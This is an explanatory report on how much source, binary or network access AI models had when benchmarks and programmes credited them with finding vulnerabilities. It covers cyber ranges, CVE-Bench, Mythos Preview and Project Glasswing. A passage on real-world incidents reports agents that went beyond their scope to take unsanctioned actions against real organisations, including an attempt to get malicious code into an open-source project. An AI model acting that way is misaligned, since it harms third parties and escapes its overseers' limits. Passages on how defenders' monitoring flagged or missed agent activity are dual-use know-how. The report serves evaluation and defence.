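The researchers report vulnerabilities in closed-source browsers and operating systems. Some could let an attacker crash servers remotely, some gave the researchers full control of smartphones through firmware flaws, and some let a restricted user take over a desktop computer. The researchers worked offline and followed the vendors' bug bounty rules.

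When Anthropic published this account in April 2026, no vendor had released a patch, so the company withheld the product names and technical details. It published cryptographic hashes for two of the findings, one a way around a smartphone's lock screen and the other a remote attack that crashes an operating system. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the code, but anyone who later receives the document can check that it matches.

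The hashes let Anthropic prove later that it had certain files in April, but they don't prove that the files describe real vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files could be empty. They promised to publish the files within 135 days of reporting each flaw to its vendor. In July 2026, Anthropic's page still showed both hashes without the files.

Even with those documents, outsiders couldn't calculate a success rate, because Carlini and colleagues don't say how many closed-source programs they searched, how many runs they made, or how many reports turned out to be false. Their account is evidence that Mythos Preview could find serious flaws in commercial binaries, but it doesn't show how reliably or cheaply the model could do so.

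Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* later reported that GPT-6 Astra found a vulnerability on an up-to-date mobile device by reverse engineering one of its system components. An app with permission only to read text messages could use the flaw to change or delete them. The flaw is a logic bug, a kind that the benchmark tests of SLYP and Veritas didn't cover.

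## Probing a remote system from outside

A remote tester has only the system's replies to work from, and the owner may be watching, whereas an analyst with a binary can run, pause and crash it in private. However, the remote tester tests the target as it is installed in practice, with its settings, accounts and neighbouring software.

### What a remote tester lacks

When the tester has a private copy of the program, a sanitizer can report the function and line where a memory error occurred. From outside, the same error may look like a missing reply, which can have other causes. If one message in 1,000 crashes the program and the network loses one reply in 200 anyway, only about one missing reply in six comes from a crash. The tester can send the message again to rule out chance, but the system may now be down, and repeated messages make the tester easier to notice.

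Failed attempts also matter more. Anthropic made about a thousand runs to find the OpenBSD flaw, and the failures cost only money because nobody was defending the copy. Against a live system, each failure carries a risk. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and q the chance that the owner notices a failed attempt and shuts the tester out. If the attempts are independent and the tester keeps going, the chance of succeeding before being shut out is

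P = p / (p + q − pq)

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, roughly the rate in the OpenBSD search, a tester whom nobody is watching will eventually succeed. If each attempt also has a 0.1% chance of getting the tester caught and stopped, the overall chance of success is about 50%. If that risk is 1% per attempt, the chance of success falls to about 9%. These figures are only a rough guide, because real defenders may react slowly and agents learn from earlier attempts. But pass@k ignores the risk of detection from extra attempts, so it can overstate what a model could do to a monitored system.

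The value of q depends on the owner's monitoring. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a trial in which the institute used AI agents to attack a test copy of its own research platform that had the same defences as the real one. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain other credentials and unexpected network traffic.

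### What a running system reveals

A configuration mistake exists only in one installation. If the hotel's staff left the guest book's administration page open to the internet with its default password, a remote tester could find the mistake, but another hotel running the same code might be safe.

A bug in the code may also be impossible to exploit from outside. Suppose the hotel puts a separate web server in front of the guest book, and this server cuts every name to 32 characters. The buffer overflow is still in the code, but no visitor can trigger it. An auditor who reports the overflow describes the program correctly but overstates the danger to this hotel.

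The institute's cloud trial produced both kinds of result. The researchers gave a coding agent the platform's source code and asked for a security review. Separately, they ran an autonomous agent inside the live environment. A security researcher also directed a model, approving each action before it ran.

The source review produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical", but many of the problems were less serious than their ratings, or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate design choices, and others were already blocked by code the model hadn't checked. This approach took the least effort to start but the most human time overall, because only the most experienced engineers could sort the reports.

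Both live approaches found a previously unknown misconfiguration that let an ordinary user reach other people's data. The attack needed five steps, and AISI judged that a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for under £150 in tokens.

The platform's engineers define much of its cloud setup in code, so a source reviewer could read many of the settings too. The live agents could also test whether an idea worked, which probably explains why their findings were more reliable.

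The trial is only indirect evidence about remote probing. The live agents started with an ordinary researcher's account and a command line inside the environment, which an outsider would not have. The approaches also differed in their scaffolds and amount of human help, so the results can't isolate the effect of the source code.

### CVE-Bench

*CVE-Bench* (2025) tests models from a position closer to an outsider's. Each of its 40 tasks uses a publicly recorded vulnerability in a web application. The applications include content management systems such as WordPress, and seven are AI or machine learning tools. Each application runs in its own set of containers (isolated software environments). The benchmark's creators wrote a working attack for each vulnerability to confirm the task is solvable.

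Every flaw in the benchmark scores at least 9.0 out of 10 on a standard severity scale. That scale gives higher scores to flaws that an attacker can use over a network, with little effort and without an account. The selection therefore favours flaws that suit a remote attacker, and a high score on the benchmark is weaker evidence of how well a model handles subtler ones.

The benchmark has two modes. In the one-day mode, the agent receives a description of the vulnerability. In the zero-day mode, it has to identify the vulnerability by interacting with the application. In both modes, it must find and exploit the vulnerability.

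*CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves while working, collects published results. The highest success rates it lists from March 2025 are 10.0% (four tasks) in the zero-day mode and 12.5% (five tasks) in the one-day mode. A description of the flaw made almost no difference to those early agents, perhaps because they couldn't have carried out most of the attacks anyway.

By February 2026, OpenAI had reported 90.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex. That figure covers only 34 of the 40 tasks, but the missing six can't explain the rise, because the model would still have scored 76.5% if it had failed all of them.

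The version of the benchmark matters more, because some of the 90% may reflect successes that newer versions would reject. OpenAI used version 1.0, and a later audit found problems with how the original benchmark judged success. Version 2.0 fixed these problems. Version 2.1 also stopped counting the ability to upload any file as a success and instead required the agent to run its own code on the server.

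OpenAI's variant also withholds the source code, so the agent has the same access as a remote black-box tester. But the agent may know more about the target than such a tester would. WordPress and many other web applications are open-source, so contamination of the training data may include their code as well as reports of their flaws. An agent that recognises an application and its version can try to recall its flaws, whereas a tester facing unfamiliar software would have to search for them.

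The zero-day mode is therefore best read as a test of whether an agent can find and use an N-day without being told which one is present. This is a realistic skill, since most of the exploited vulnerabilities in the analysis TechRadar reported were N-days. To measure how well an agent discovers unknown flaws with the same access, an evaluator would need private applications, like the programs in SRE-Bench, or flaws newer than the model's training data.

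### From single targets to cyber ranges

A real intruder usually has to get through several systems. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the institute had moved from capture-the-flag puzzles to cyber ranges because the puzzles were unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing a defender's monitoring. The ranges were to include different operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools.

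The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Its designers planted a route for the attacker to find. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. The first version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer one in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts according to Digital Watch, but in 3 of 10 according to the article on Mythos.

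A range score depends on every step in the chain. If an agent had the same independent chance of success at each of 32 steps, that chance would have to be 96.3% for it to complete 3 runs in 10, and 98.4% to complete 6 in 10. Real agents can retry a step, and some steps are much harder than others, but the calculation shows how a small improvement in reliability can double a range score. An agent could also probe remote services very well and still score zero because it failed at something else.

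### Zero Energy

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published in December 2026, reports results from Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range so far. It describes the range as a test of whether models can discover and exploit an attack path that nobody planted. Any route in had to come from the ordinary workings of the network or from mistakes its designers had missed.

The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it over five months with SpecterOps, a US security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network has separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. Its defences include a dedicated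 workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and protective software on individual computers.

The models started on a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security testing tools. They had a network connection but no credentials for the company's systems. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section, and they proved it by retrieving a stored credential.

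| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

GPT-6 Astra made a twelfth attempt, but an unrelated infrastructure fault cut it short. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a reliable ability under these conditions, but they don't mean the model never fails. A model with a true success rate of 78% would solve all 12 about 5% of the time.

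The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) criticises coverage that compared those five hours with the five months spent building the test. Building a test and passing it are different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how long a skilled human attacker would have needed.

According to the institute, the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. The institute hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Models guess and check in a similar way when they have a private copy, but the Astra models ran their experiments against the target itself.

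The test conditions helped the models. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute ran an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November, before the model's launch, and disabled the cyber safeguards on all three models. The results therefore measure the models' ability without the refusals and filters that a member of the public would face when using the released model.

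The network also had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alarms and respond. In the formula above, this makes q close to zero for anything the automatic defences don't stop. A model could spend 15 or 40 hours experimenting without anyone shutting it out. The range didn't measure whether it could do the same work without setting off alarms, or quickly enough to finish before a security team responded.

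Some technical protections were missing too. The institute turned off a set of Windows features, including one that isolates stored credentials, because they worked badly on the range's virtual machines. The goal was to retrieve a credential, so turning them off may have made some routes easier. The systems also lacked patches issued from September 2026 onwards.

The network has no cloud services, real users or old, forgotten systems, all of which can give an attacker more ways in. But because it is small, the attacker also has less to search through.

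The most important limit for measuring access was an error in the range's router, which let the models reach protected internal services directly from the starting machine. They were supposed to break into the company's outward-facing computers first. Thesis9 reports that, in the institute's view, the models effectively began from "assumed compromise", as if they already had a foothold. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in the same range, so the error didn't make the rest of the task easy. But it let the models skip the part that most resembles an attack from the internet.

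In the next version, the institute plans to test models that start from outside separately from those that start with an existing foothold. It regards the results as a lower bound, since a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

### Which parts of a range count as remote probing

An agent's access changes as it moves through a network. It may know nothing about a computer except how it replies, then take control of it and read everything on it. The stages of a typical range run therefore fall under different access levels:

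| Stage | What the agent can see | Access level |
|---|---|---|
| Contacting a service from the starting machine, without a login | The service's replies | Remote black-box probing |
| Contacting another service with credentials found on the way | The replies, and whatever the account can open | Remote probing with credentials |
| Working on a computer that it controls | Programs, settings and stored data | Usually binary-only access to that computer's software |

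The Zero Energy models began in the first row. Zorz reports that the institute gave them only the objective, so they started without source code or any hint about a flaw. They had no internet access during the runs, so they couldn't download the target software or look up reports of its flaws. They could still use what they remembered from training, and Windows is extensively documented.

The router error changed the models' position in the network more than the information they had about its services. They could contact systems that an outsider couldn't reach, but they still had no login or code for those systems. Their early work therefore counts as remote black-box probing from inside the network.

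Later stages are harder to classify. An agent that controls a computer can normally copy programs from it and study them elsewhere. Neither Zorz nor Thesis9 mentions whether the models did so, and each run has only a single pass-or-fail result. Twelve successes therefore don't amount to a 100% score for remote probing, because the models may have done an unknown share of the work using binaries or credentials they had picked up.

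A new route through a network is also different from a new vulnerability in a product. The institute credits the models with new techniques and original research, but such a technique can rely on a configuration mistake, a known weakness or a zero-day. Neither Zorz nor Thesis9 reports that the models found a zero-day in any vendor's software. Because the range lacked recent patches, the vendor could already have fixed any software flaw the models found.

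A model can reach "Critical", OpenAI's highest risk grade for cybersecurity, if it can find and develop working zero-day exploits in many hardened real-world systems without human help. It can also qualify by devising and carrying out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. According to Thesis9, the institute's results support the rating on this second ground, which doesn't depend on finding a zero-day.

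Tests on real products give better evidence of whether a model can find new flaws. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite sets models security objectives on real software and hardware with no planted vulnerabilities. The success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra. It rose from 15% to 30% on medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top grade, "Elite".

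Some FrontierCyber challenges require a new vulnerability, and others can be solved with a known one. The suite grades challenges by difficulty, so its grades, like the institute's grades of expertise, don't separate remote targets from software the model can inspect directly. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored nearly the same on the first three grades, which suggests that the grades didn't track how difficult the challenges were for that model.

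### AI agents in real systems

In 2026, several organisations disclosed that agents had acted on real systems outside their tests. According to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached such systems during security evaluations over the summer. In most cases, they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. The agents started outside these systems and mostly relied on poor security practice, so a software audit would not have been a good guide to whether they would succeed.

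The AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident in July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the actions came from a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public open-source project, but a human maintainer refused it. The most serious attempts all failed, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

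AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they didn't break out of a closed environment. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope. AISI doesn't think the prompt fully explains the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way with correct instructions.

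This incident reveals a lot about how agents pursue a goal but little about how well they find flaws from outside. The main target was an open-source project, whose code anyone can read, and the agent tried to get past the people who guard it. CyberScoop reports that, around the same time, a private cybersecurity tester disclosed that models in its tests had exploited real systems on the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic had already made similar disclosures.

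Criminals and other attackers also use AI agents on purpose. In September 2026, attacks had not yet risen to match the record number of software patches. By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency said none of the weaknesses involved were new. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and attackers often used openly available models and software first designed for authorised security tests.

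These attackers did not have the source code of a private installation or, as far as the NCSC could tell, any previously unknown flaw. They needed a model that could recognise familiar weaknesses across many remote systems and keep trying. CVE-Bench's zero-day mode comes closer to measuring this ability than an open-ended search for bugs in source code, even though the vulnerabilities it uses are years old relative to current models.

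## Targets that fit more than one access level

The same program can fall under different access levels for different people. A software company can read the source code of its own product, while its customers have only the binary. An intruder may attack that product over the internet using a flaw that somebody else found in the source code. An evaluator therefore has to assign the level based on what a particular searcher could read and reach at a particular time.

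### Found in source code, used over a network

In March 2026, the FreeBSD project fixed a 17-year-old flaw in how file-sharing servers running its open-source operating system check incoming messages. An attacker could use the flaw, CVE-2026-4747, to take complete control of such a server over the internet. In its security advisory, FreeBSD (2026) credits the discovery to "Nicholas Carlini using Claude".

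Carlini and colleagues gave the model, Mythos Preview, the source code and a copy it could run in an environment cut off from other systems, so it did not find the flaw over the internet. They asked it to find vulnerabilities and write exploits so that they could judge which vulnerabilities were the most serious. After several hours and hundreds of files, the model returned a working attack without further human help.

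The search was therefore source-available auditing. Someone who used the flaw against a stranger's server would need only a network connection, but they would already know the flaw and could read the same public code as the model, so the attack wouldn't be remote black-box probing.

Access at discovery is what the searcher could read and reach while looking for the flaw, and access at attack is what the attacker can read and reach while using it. "Remote" in an advisory describes the attack. The FreeBSD finding shows that Mythos Preview can find remotely usable flaws in source code, but it doesn't show that the model could have found this one from a server's replies.

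Source code also doesn't answer some questions about an attack. Only servers that have loaded a particular part of the operating system are vulnerable, and the attack depends on facts about the individual machine. Carlini and colleagues write that they might have dismissed the flaw after reading the code, because they would have expected a standard defence to block it. Trying to build an exploit showed that the compiler had not applied that defence at this point in the program. A model with source code but no compiled copy could have made the same mistake.

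The advisory is inconsistent about whether an attacker needs credentials. Its problem description states that an attacker doesn't have to log in, but its impact section refers to "an authenticated user". In *rpcsec_gss*, the public note on the fix, the developer markj (2026) wrote that an unauthenticated user could carry out the attack, which agrees with Carlini and colleagues. An evaluator who relied on the impact section alone would have recorded the wrong access at attack.

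### A service built from open parts

Many online services combine public code with private code. According to Carlini and colleagues, nearly every major service that handles video relies on FFmpeg, whose source code anyone can read. Suppose the hotel's guest book lets visitors leave a video greeting and uses FFmpeg to convert it. An outsider can study FFmpeg but can't see the hotel's own code, its settings or which version of FFmpeg it runs.

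If a hotel's online service combines FFmpeg with private code, the access level depends on whether the target is FFmpeg, the private code, or the whole service. Searching FFmpeg for vulnerabilities is source-available auditing, even if the searcher hopes to attack the hotel. Searching the private code through the hotel's website is remote black-box probing. If the target is the whole service, the searcher has source code for FFmpeg but only replies from the rest, so neither label is accurate alone.

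A model can also combine the two kinds of search. It could find a flaw in FFmpeg on its own computer and then have to check whether the hotel's system is exposed to it. Checking requires contact with that system, but far less guesswork than searching it without knowing what it contains.

Some services consist almost entirely of public code. If a hotel installs an ordinary copy of WordPress and changes only the settings, an outsider can read nearly everything except those settings and the stored data. A test that gives the model just the site's address then counts as remote black-box probing only if the model can't download WordPress. If it has internet access, the evaluator should report the test as remote with source code available.

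### Closed firmware on an open base

Firmware is the software that starts a device and controls its hardware. Most hardware makers build their computers' firmware from EDK II, an open-source project, and distribute it as a binary. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* described a flaw that an internal research model had found in EDK II. The flaw is in code that lets a machine load its operating system over a network, which companies do when they set up many servers at once.

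Google found a UEFI flaw in May, four months before Anthropic's model found it, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). Google's system, built on its Gemini models, compared candidate findings, removed duplicates and, before an engineer saw the report, tested whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. Anthropic's model worked from the code alone, without crash reports or testing tools.

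Both companies' models searched the open base, so the access level at discovery was source-available auditing. Anthropic's model had no running copy of its target, whereas Mythos Preview could run FreeBSD as well as read its source. Source-available auditing can therefore include searches with and without a running copy.

An attacker targeting a real server needs no password but has to reach the machine over the network during its brief startup. With that access, the attacker can crash the machine and stop it from starting. Running code on it also requires knowing the exact firmware build, which the public EDK II code doesn't supply because each maker compiles its own version. The most serious attack therefore combines a flaw from the source code, details of a particular binary and a network connection.

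If an evaluator gave a model only one maker's firmware file, the test would be binary-only reverse engineering, even though much of the file came from public code. If the model also had the source for that public code, EDK II, the evaluator should say so, because the model could compare the source with the binary. The maker's own additions would still be available only as a binary.

Publishing source code doesn't guarantee that anyone examines it. The part of EDK II with the flaw had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023. In January 2024, researchers disclosed nine other flaws in the same package but not this one. Two companies' models then found it within about four months of each other, which suggests that several strong models could have found it. The accounts don't show how many similar flaws the models missed.

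### Binaries that keep their names

Searching a binary that still has its symbol names counts as binary-only reverse engineering, but the names can make the code much easier to understand. Zheng and colleagues give an example from image-reading code in which one function reserves memory for a table, another fills the table, and a third reads from it without a necessary check. An analyst with the original names can see that all three functions handle the same table. In a stripped binary, the analyst first has to work this out by tracing how the data moves.

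A compiler can also include debugging information, which *SK2Decompile* describes as a map from the machine code back to source lines, variable names and data structures. A binary with this map is closer to source code than one with only a symbol table, though the analyst still doesn't have the programmers' statements or comments.

Even correct names don't restore the original source code. *REBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for recovering names and types from stripped binaries, notes that decompilers often produce a different number of variables than the source had. When that happens, the original names can't be matched one to one with the variables in the output.

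The effect of stripping also depends on what a test measures. *SoK* evaluated methods for recovering source code on 45,000 samples and found that stripping mainly made the recovered code harder to read. This may matter little for a model that has to reproduce a function's behaviour, but it could matter much more for an auditor who needs to know what the function was meant to do.

File names and product descriptions can mislead evaluators about a target's access level. Lee, Kim and Zhang tested Windows components that came without many of their names, but the researchers restored those names before the agents searched. An evaluator should therefore record what the model could see after preparation, rather than how the vendor shipped the file.

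### Patches to closed software

A vendor that fixes a closed-source product usually sends customers a new binary, and anyone who kept the old one can compare the two. In the hotel's guest book program, the comparison might show that a limit of 64 has become 32. The analyst still has to work out that the number limits the length of a name, but doesn't have to search the whole program for something suspicious.

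An analyst who compares a program's binaries from before and after a patch still has binary-only access, because they have no source code. The difference between the binaries is a hint, as any patch is, so a test that supplies both versions measures how well a model can explain a known flaw rather than how well it can discover one.

An open-source patch usually reveals more than a closed-source one. FreeBSD released its fix as binary updates and as a source patch that anyone could read. In the accompanying note, markj named the faulty function, explained the missing check and said what an attacker could do. A closed-source vendor can leave out this explanation and combine the fix with unrelated changes, which leaves the analyst more differences to sort through.

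Carlini and colleagues call a patch "a roadmap to the bug" and consider N-days more dangerous than zero-days in some ways. They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel from 2024 and 2025. The model chose 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to write exploits for these succeeded. Linux is open source and the model started from known flaws, so the result shows how dangerous a known flaw can be, but not how well the model would find one by comparing two closed binaries.

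A patch can also lead a model to a new vulnerability. The vendor may have corrected a mistake in one place and left the same mistake elsewhere, or the fix may be incomplete. If a model finds the remaining flaw, the evaluator should record both that the discovery is new and that the patch provided a hint.

### Source code that a model reconstructed

When Anthropic searched closed-source products, Mythos Preview first wrote plausible source code from each binary and then looked for flaws in it. One could argue that this made the target source-available, since the model could then read named functions, search for a word and follow data from file to file, much as it would in an open-source project. *VulDec* (2026), which describes a system for finding flaws in binaries, argues that turning a binary into source is useful because it lets an analyst use methods for source code, which are far more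 mature.

The argument is strongest if the reconstruction behaves exactly like the binary. Any flaw in one would then also be in the other, and whether the programmers or a model wrote the text would make little difference to the search.

However, the reconstruction contains no new evidence about the program, because everything in it comes from the binary or from the model's guesses. A name like "guest_name_limit" is evidence of what a number was for if the original programmer chose it, but if a model invented it, the name is only a guess, and a wrong guess can look just as convincing as a right one.

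Models may also write code that looks flawless but subtly differs from the binary's behaviour, according to *SoK*. A model reconstructing the guest book might write 32 as the limit because that is the sensible number, and so remove the flaw. Tests can miss errors of this kind. *SoK* found that a function may compile on its own even though the model is wrong about how other functions should call it. The methods it tested also did much worse on languages other than C.

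*VulDec* reports that static vulnerability detectors designed for real source code also tend to perform worse or fail on decompiled code. These detectors look for flaws without running the program.

Anthropic's search should count as binary-only reverse engineering. If reconstructing the source moved a success into the source-available category, a model would be credited with fewer binary-only successes as it got better at reading binaries. If the evaluator or another model supplies the reconstruction, the level stays the same, but the report should say who made it, because the tested model has skipped part of the work.

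### Programs the model already knows

A model may recognise a binary as a well-known open-source program and remember some of its source code. The access level is still binary-only, because the evaluator gave the model only the binary. But success may not carry over to programs the model has never seen, which is why SRE-Bench keeps its programs private.

A model's memory of a program differs from access because it is part of the model, so an evaluator can't remove it for one test and restore it for the next. It will also help in any real search of that program. But if the model downloads the source from the internet during the test, it has gained access that the evaluator could have blocked, and the test is no longer binary-only.

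Testing on zero-days solves only part of this problem, because a model that has never seen the flaw may still have memorised the rest of the program. Finding a zero-day in the binary of a popular open-source tool is good evidence that a model can discover vulnerabilities, but weaker evidence that it can reverse engineer software.

Recognizing the program can also cause a model to make mistakes. *REBENCH* notes that functions with the same name often have different code in different versions or projects. A model that identifies the program but recalls the wrong version could report a flaw that this binary doesn't have, or miss one that a later change introduced. An evaluator can check for recognition by asking the model to name the program and by repeating the test on a private program of similar size and design, although no two programs match perfectly.

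### Vendors and leaked source code

A vendor that audits its own closed product with the source code is doing source-available auditing, because the level depends on the searcher's access, not the public's. The AI Security Institute did this when it gave a coding agent the code of its own research platform. Anthropic first released Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers, and any of those companies could use it the same way on its own closed code.

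Leaked source code gives whoever holds it source-level access, whether or not they have a right to it. But a leak may be incomplete, several years old or impossible to compile. Someone with an old version can audit it, but then has to check the current binary or a live system to see whether any flaw they found is still there. For threat forecasts, it also matters whether attackers or defenders hold the source, since a vendor can fix the flaws it finds.

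### What an evaluation has to record

"Source-available", "binary-only" and "remote" are useful labels, but each can describe several different tests. Evaluators should identify the target and its version, what the model could read, and which systems it could use. They should also report any credentials, internet access or hints the model had, and whether it could have known the program from training. If a test covers both discovery and attack, they should record each separately.

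The FreeBSD finding shows how much the two can differ. The right-hand column describes an outsider who attacks a server after the fix became public:

| What to record | Mythos Preview's search | A later attack on a stranger's server |
|---|---|---|
| Target | FreeBSD's code before the fix | One unpatched server with the affected component loaded |
| Code to read | Full source code | The same public source code |
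| Systems to use | A private copy | A server that someone else controls, over a network |
| Credentials | Control of its own copy | None |
| Internet access | None | Unrestricted |
| Hints about the flaw | None | The advisory, the patch and the note on the fix |
| Familiarity | A public program with an unknown flaw | A public program with a known flaw |

If access changes during a run, as it does in a cyber range, the evaluator should record the access the agent had when it found each flaw. If the agent found a flaw only after copying a program from a computer it had taken over, the discovery counts as binary-only reverse engineering, even though the agent began with only a network connection.

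## The access that AI bug discovery programmes had

Organisations that run large AI bug searches usually announce a total, such as 81 new flaws in Firefox, and say less about what the model could read. Most of these totals come from source-available auditing. The exceptions include SLYP's Windows findings, part of a study by the security company Forescout, and a contest held before language models could do this work.

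### DARPA's two contests

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has run two contests for machines that find and fix vulnerabilities without human help. The machines had only binaries in the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, but were given source code in the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025.

For the Cyber Grand Challenge, programmers wrote small programs with planted flaws and compiled them for a simplified operating system that offered only seven basic services. Seven machines reached the final, and Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, won. Each machine had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, demonstrate them on its rivals' copies and patch its own.

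The qualifying round in 2015 used 131 programs. The security firm Trail of Bits reported that its machine found flaws in 65 of them and repaired 94, though it didn't reach the final. The second number is higher because a machine could add general protections to a program without knowing where the flaw was. In *Driller* (2016), Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, whose team came third in the final, tested their method on 126 of the qualifying programs. It crashed 77, compared with 68 for fuzzing alone.

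These machines used fuzzing and symbolic execution, so the lack of source code hindered them less than it would a language model. The simplified operating system also removed much of the work of analysing a real binary. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how they would have done on commercial software.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge had teams combine language models with such tools and apply them to widely used open-source projects in C and Java. The organisers planted flaws in the projects and supplied the source code and entry points for running it. Some tasks covered a whole project, while others gave the system a recent code change and required it to find flaws the change had introduced, which is a strong hint about where to look.

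| Stage | Planted flaws found | Planted flaws patched | Real flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semifinal, 2024 | 22 of 59 | 15 | 1 |
| Final, 2025 | 54 | 43 | 18 |

Published sources put the number of planted flaws in the final at either 63 or 70, so the machines found either 86% or 77% of them. They also wrote 11 patches for real flaws. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

The 54 is a combined result for seven systems. The runner-up, from Trail of Bits, found 28 of the planted flaws. A buyer of one system should expect its individual result, not the combined total. The 18 real flaws can't be given as a share of all the real flaws present, because that total is unknown, as in any search for unknown bugs.

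### Google's Big Sleep

The real flaw from the 2024 semifinal was in SQLite, and it prompted Google researchers to try their own agent, Big Sleep, on the same database. Big Sleep is a joint project of Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. In November 2024, the team announced that the agent had found an exploitable memory error in SQLite. SQLite's developers had fixed the error the day Google reported it, before it reached an official release.

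Big Sleep could read SQLite's source code and run the program under a debugger. The researchers also showed it recent changes to the code and asked it to look for similar problems that remained. They later fuzzed SQLite for 150 hours of processor time without finding the flaw Big Sleep had found. That comparison favours Big Sleep somewhat, because the fuzzer couldn't use the clue in the recent changes.

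In July 2025, Google reported a second SQLite flaw, which attackers already knew about and seemed to be preparing to use. Google's threat intelligence team had passed on signs of this, so the search began with outside information about the target. In August, Google listed Big Sleep's first 20 publicly reported vulnerabilities, in open-source software such as FFmpeg and the image tool ImageMagick. The list didn't include how many programs the agent had searched or how often it had failed.

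### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could secure their own software. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), about 40 organisations had the model in early May, including Glasswing's 12 members. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the model.

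These organisations had the source code of their own software. Cloudflare, which runs network services for other companies' websites, used the model on its own code repositories. Mozilla used it on Firefox, whose code is public.

Mozilla's results can be compared with its earlier work with Anthropic on an older model. Digital Watch's *Anthropic and Mozilla collaborate to uncover critical Firefox vulnerabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 new flaws in the browser in two weeks. Fourteen were high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. Anthropic estimated that finding the bugs cost about a tenth as much as writing exploits for them. The few exploits that Opus 4.6 wrote worked only in a test version of Firefox without some of its protections.

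With Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release, Firefox 150. Epoch AI reports that Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although it found no entirely new classes of vulnerability. This search was larger than the first and covered more than two weeks' work, so finding twelve times as many flaws doesn't mean the model was twelve times as capable.

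Other partners described the model's usefulness without giving a success rate. Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks found that it could combine several minor bugs into a serious attack, and this helped them decide which minor bugs to fix first. Amazon's cloud business found ways to strengthen code in some of its best-tested environments. Palo Alto Networks estimated that Mythos Preview and other leading models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, which is a measure of the work saved rather than the share of flaws found.

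The curl maintainers gave the most modest assessment, confirming one low-severity flaw from the model's five reports. Several AI code scanners had examined curl before Glasswing, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than those tools.

This result has at least two explanations. Mythos Preview may be no better than the earlier scanners at finding bugs in this kind of code, or those scanners and years of human review may have left few bugs to find. Running Mythos Preview and the earlier scanners on a version of curl from before any of the scans would help distinguish between these explanations. Epoch AI also notes that the curl maintainers and Cloudflare both thought there were few false reports. Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits may explain this, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

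### OpenAI's open-source programme

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a similar effort for open-source software, which pairs the company's models with Trail of Bits engineers who review findings before sending them to maintainers. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) reports that more than 30 projects are participating. Trail of Bits wants to find bugs before such models produce more reports than maintainers can handle.

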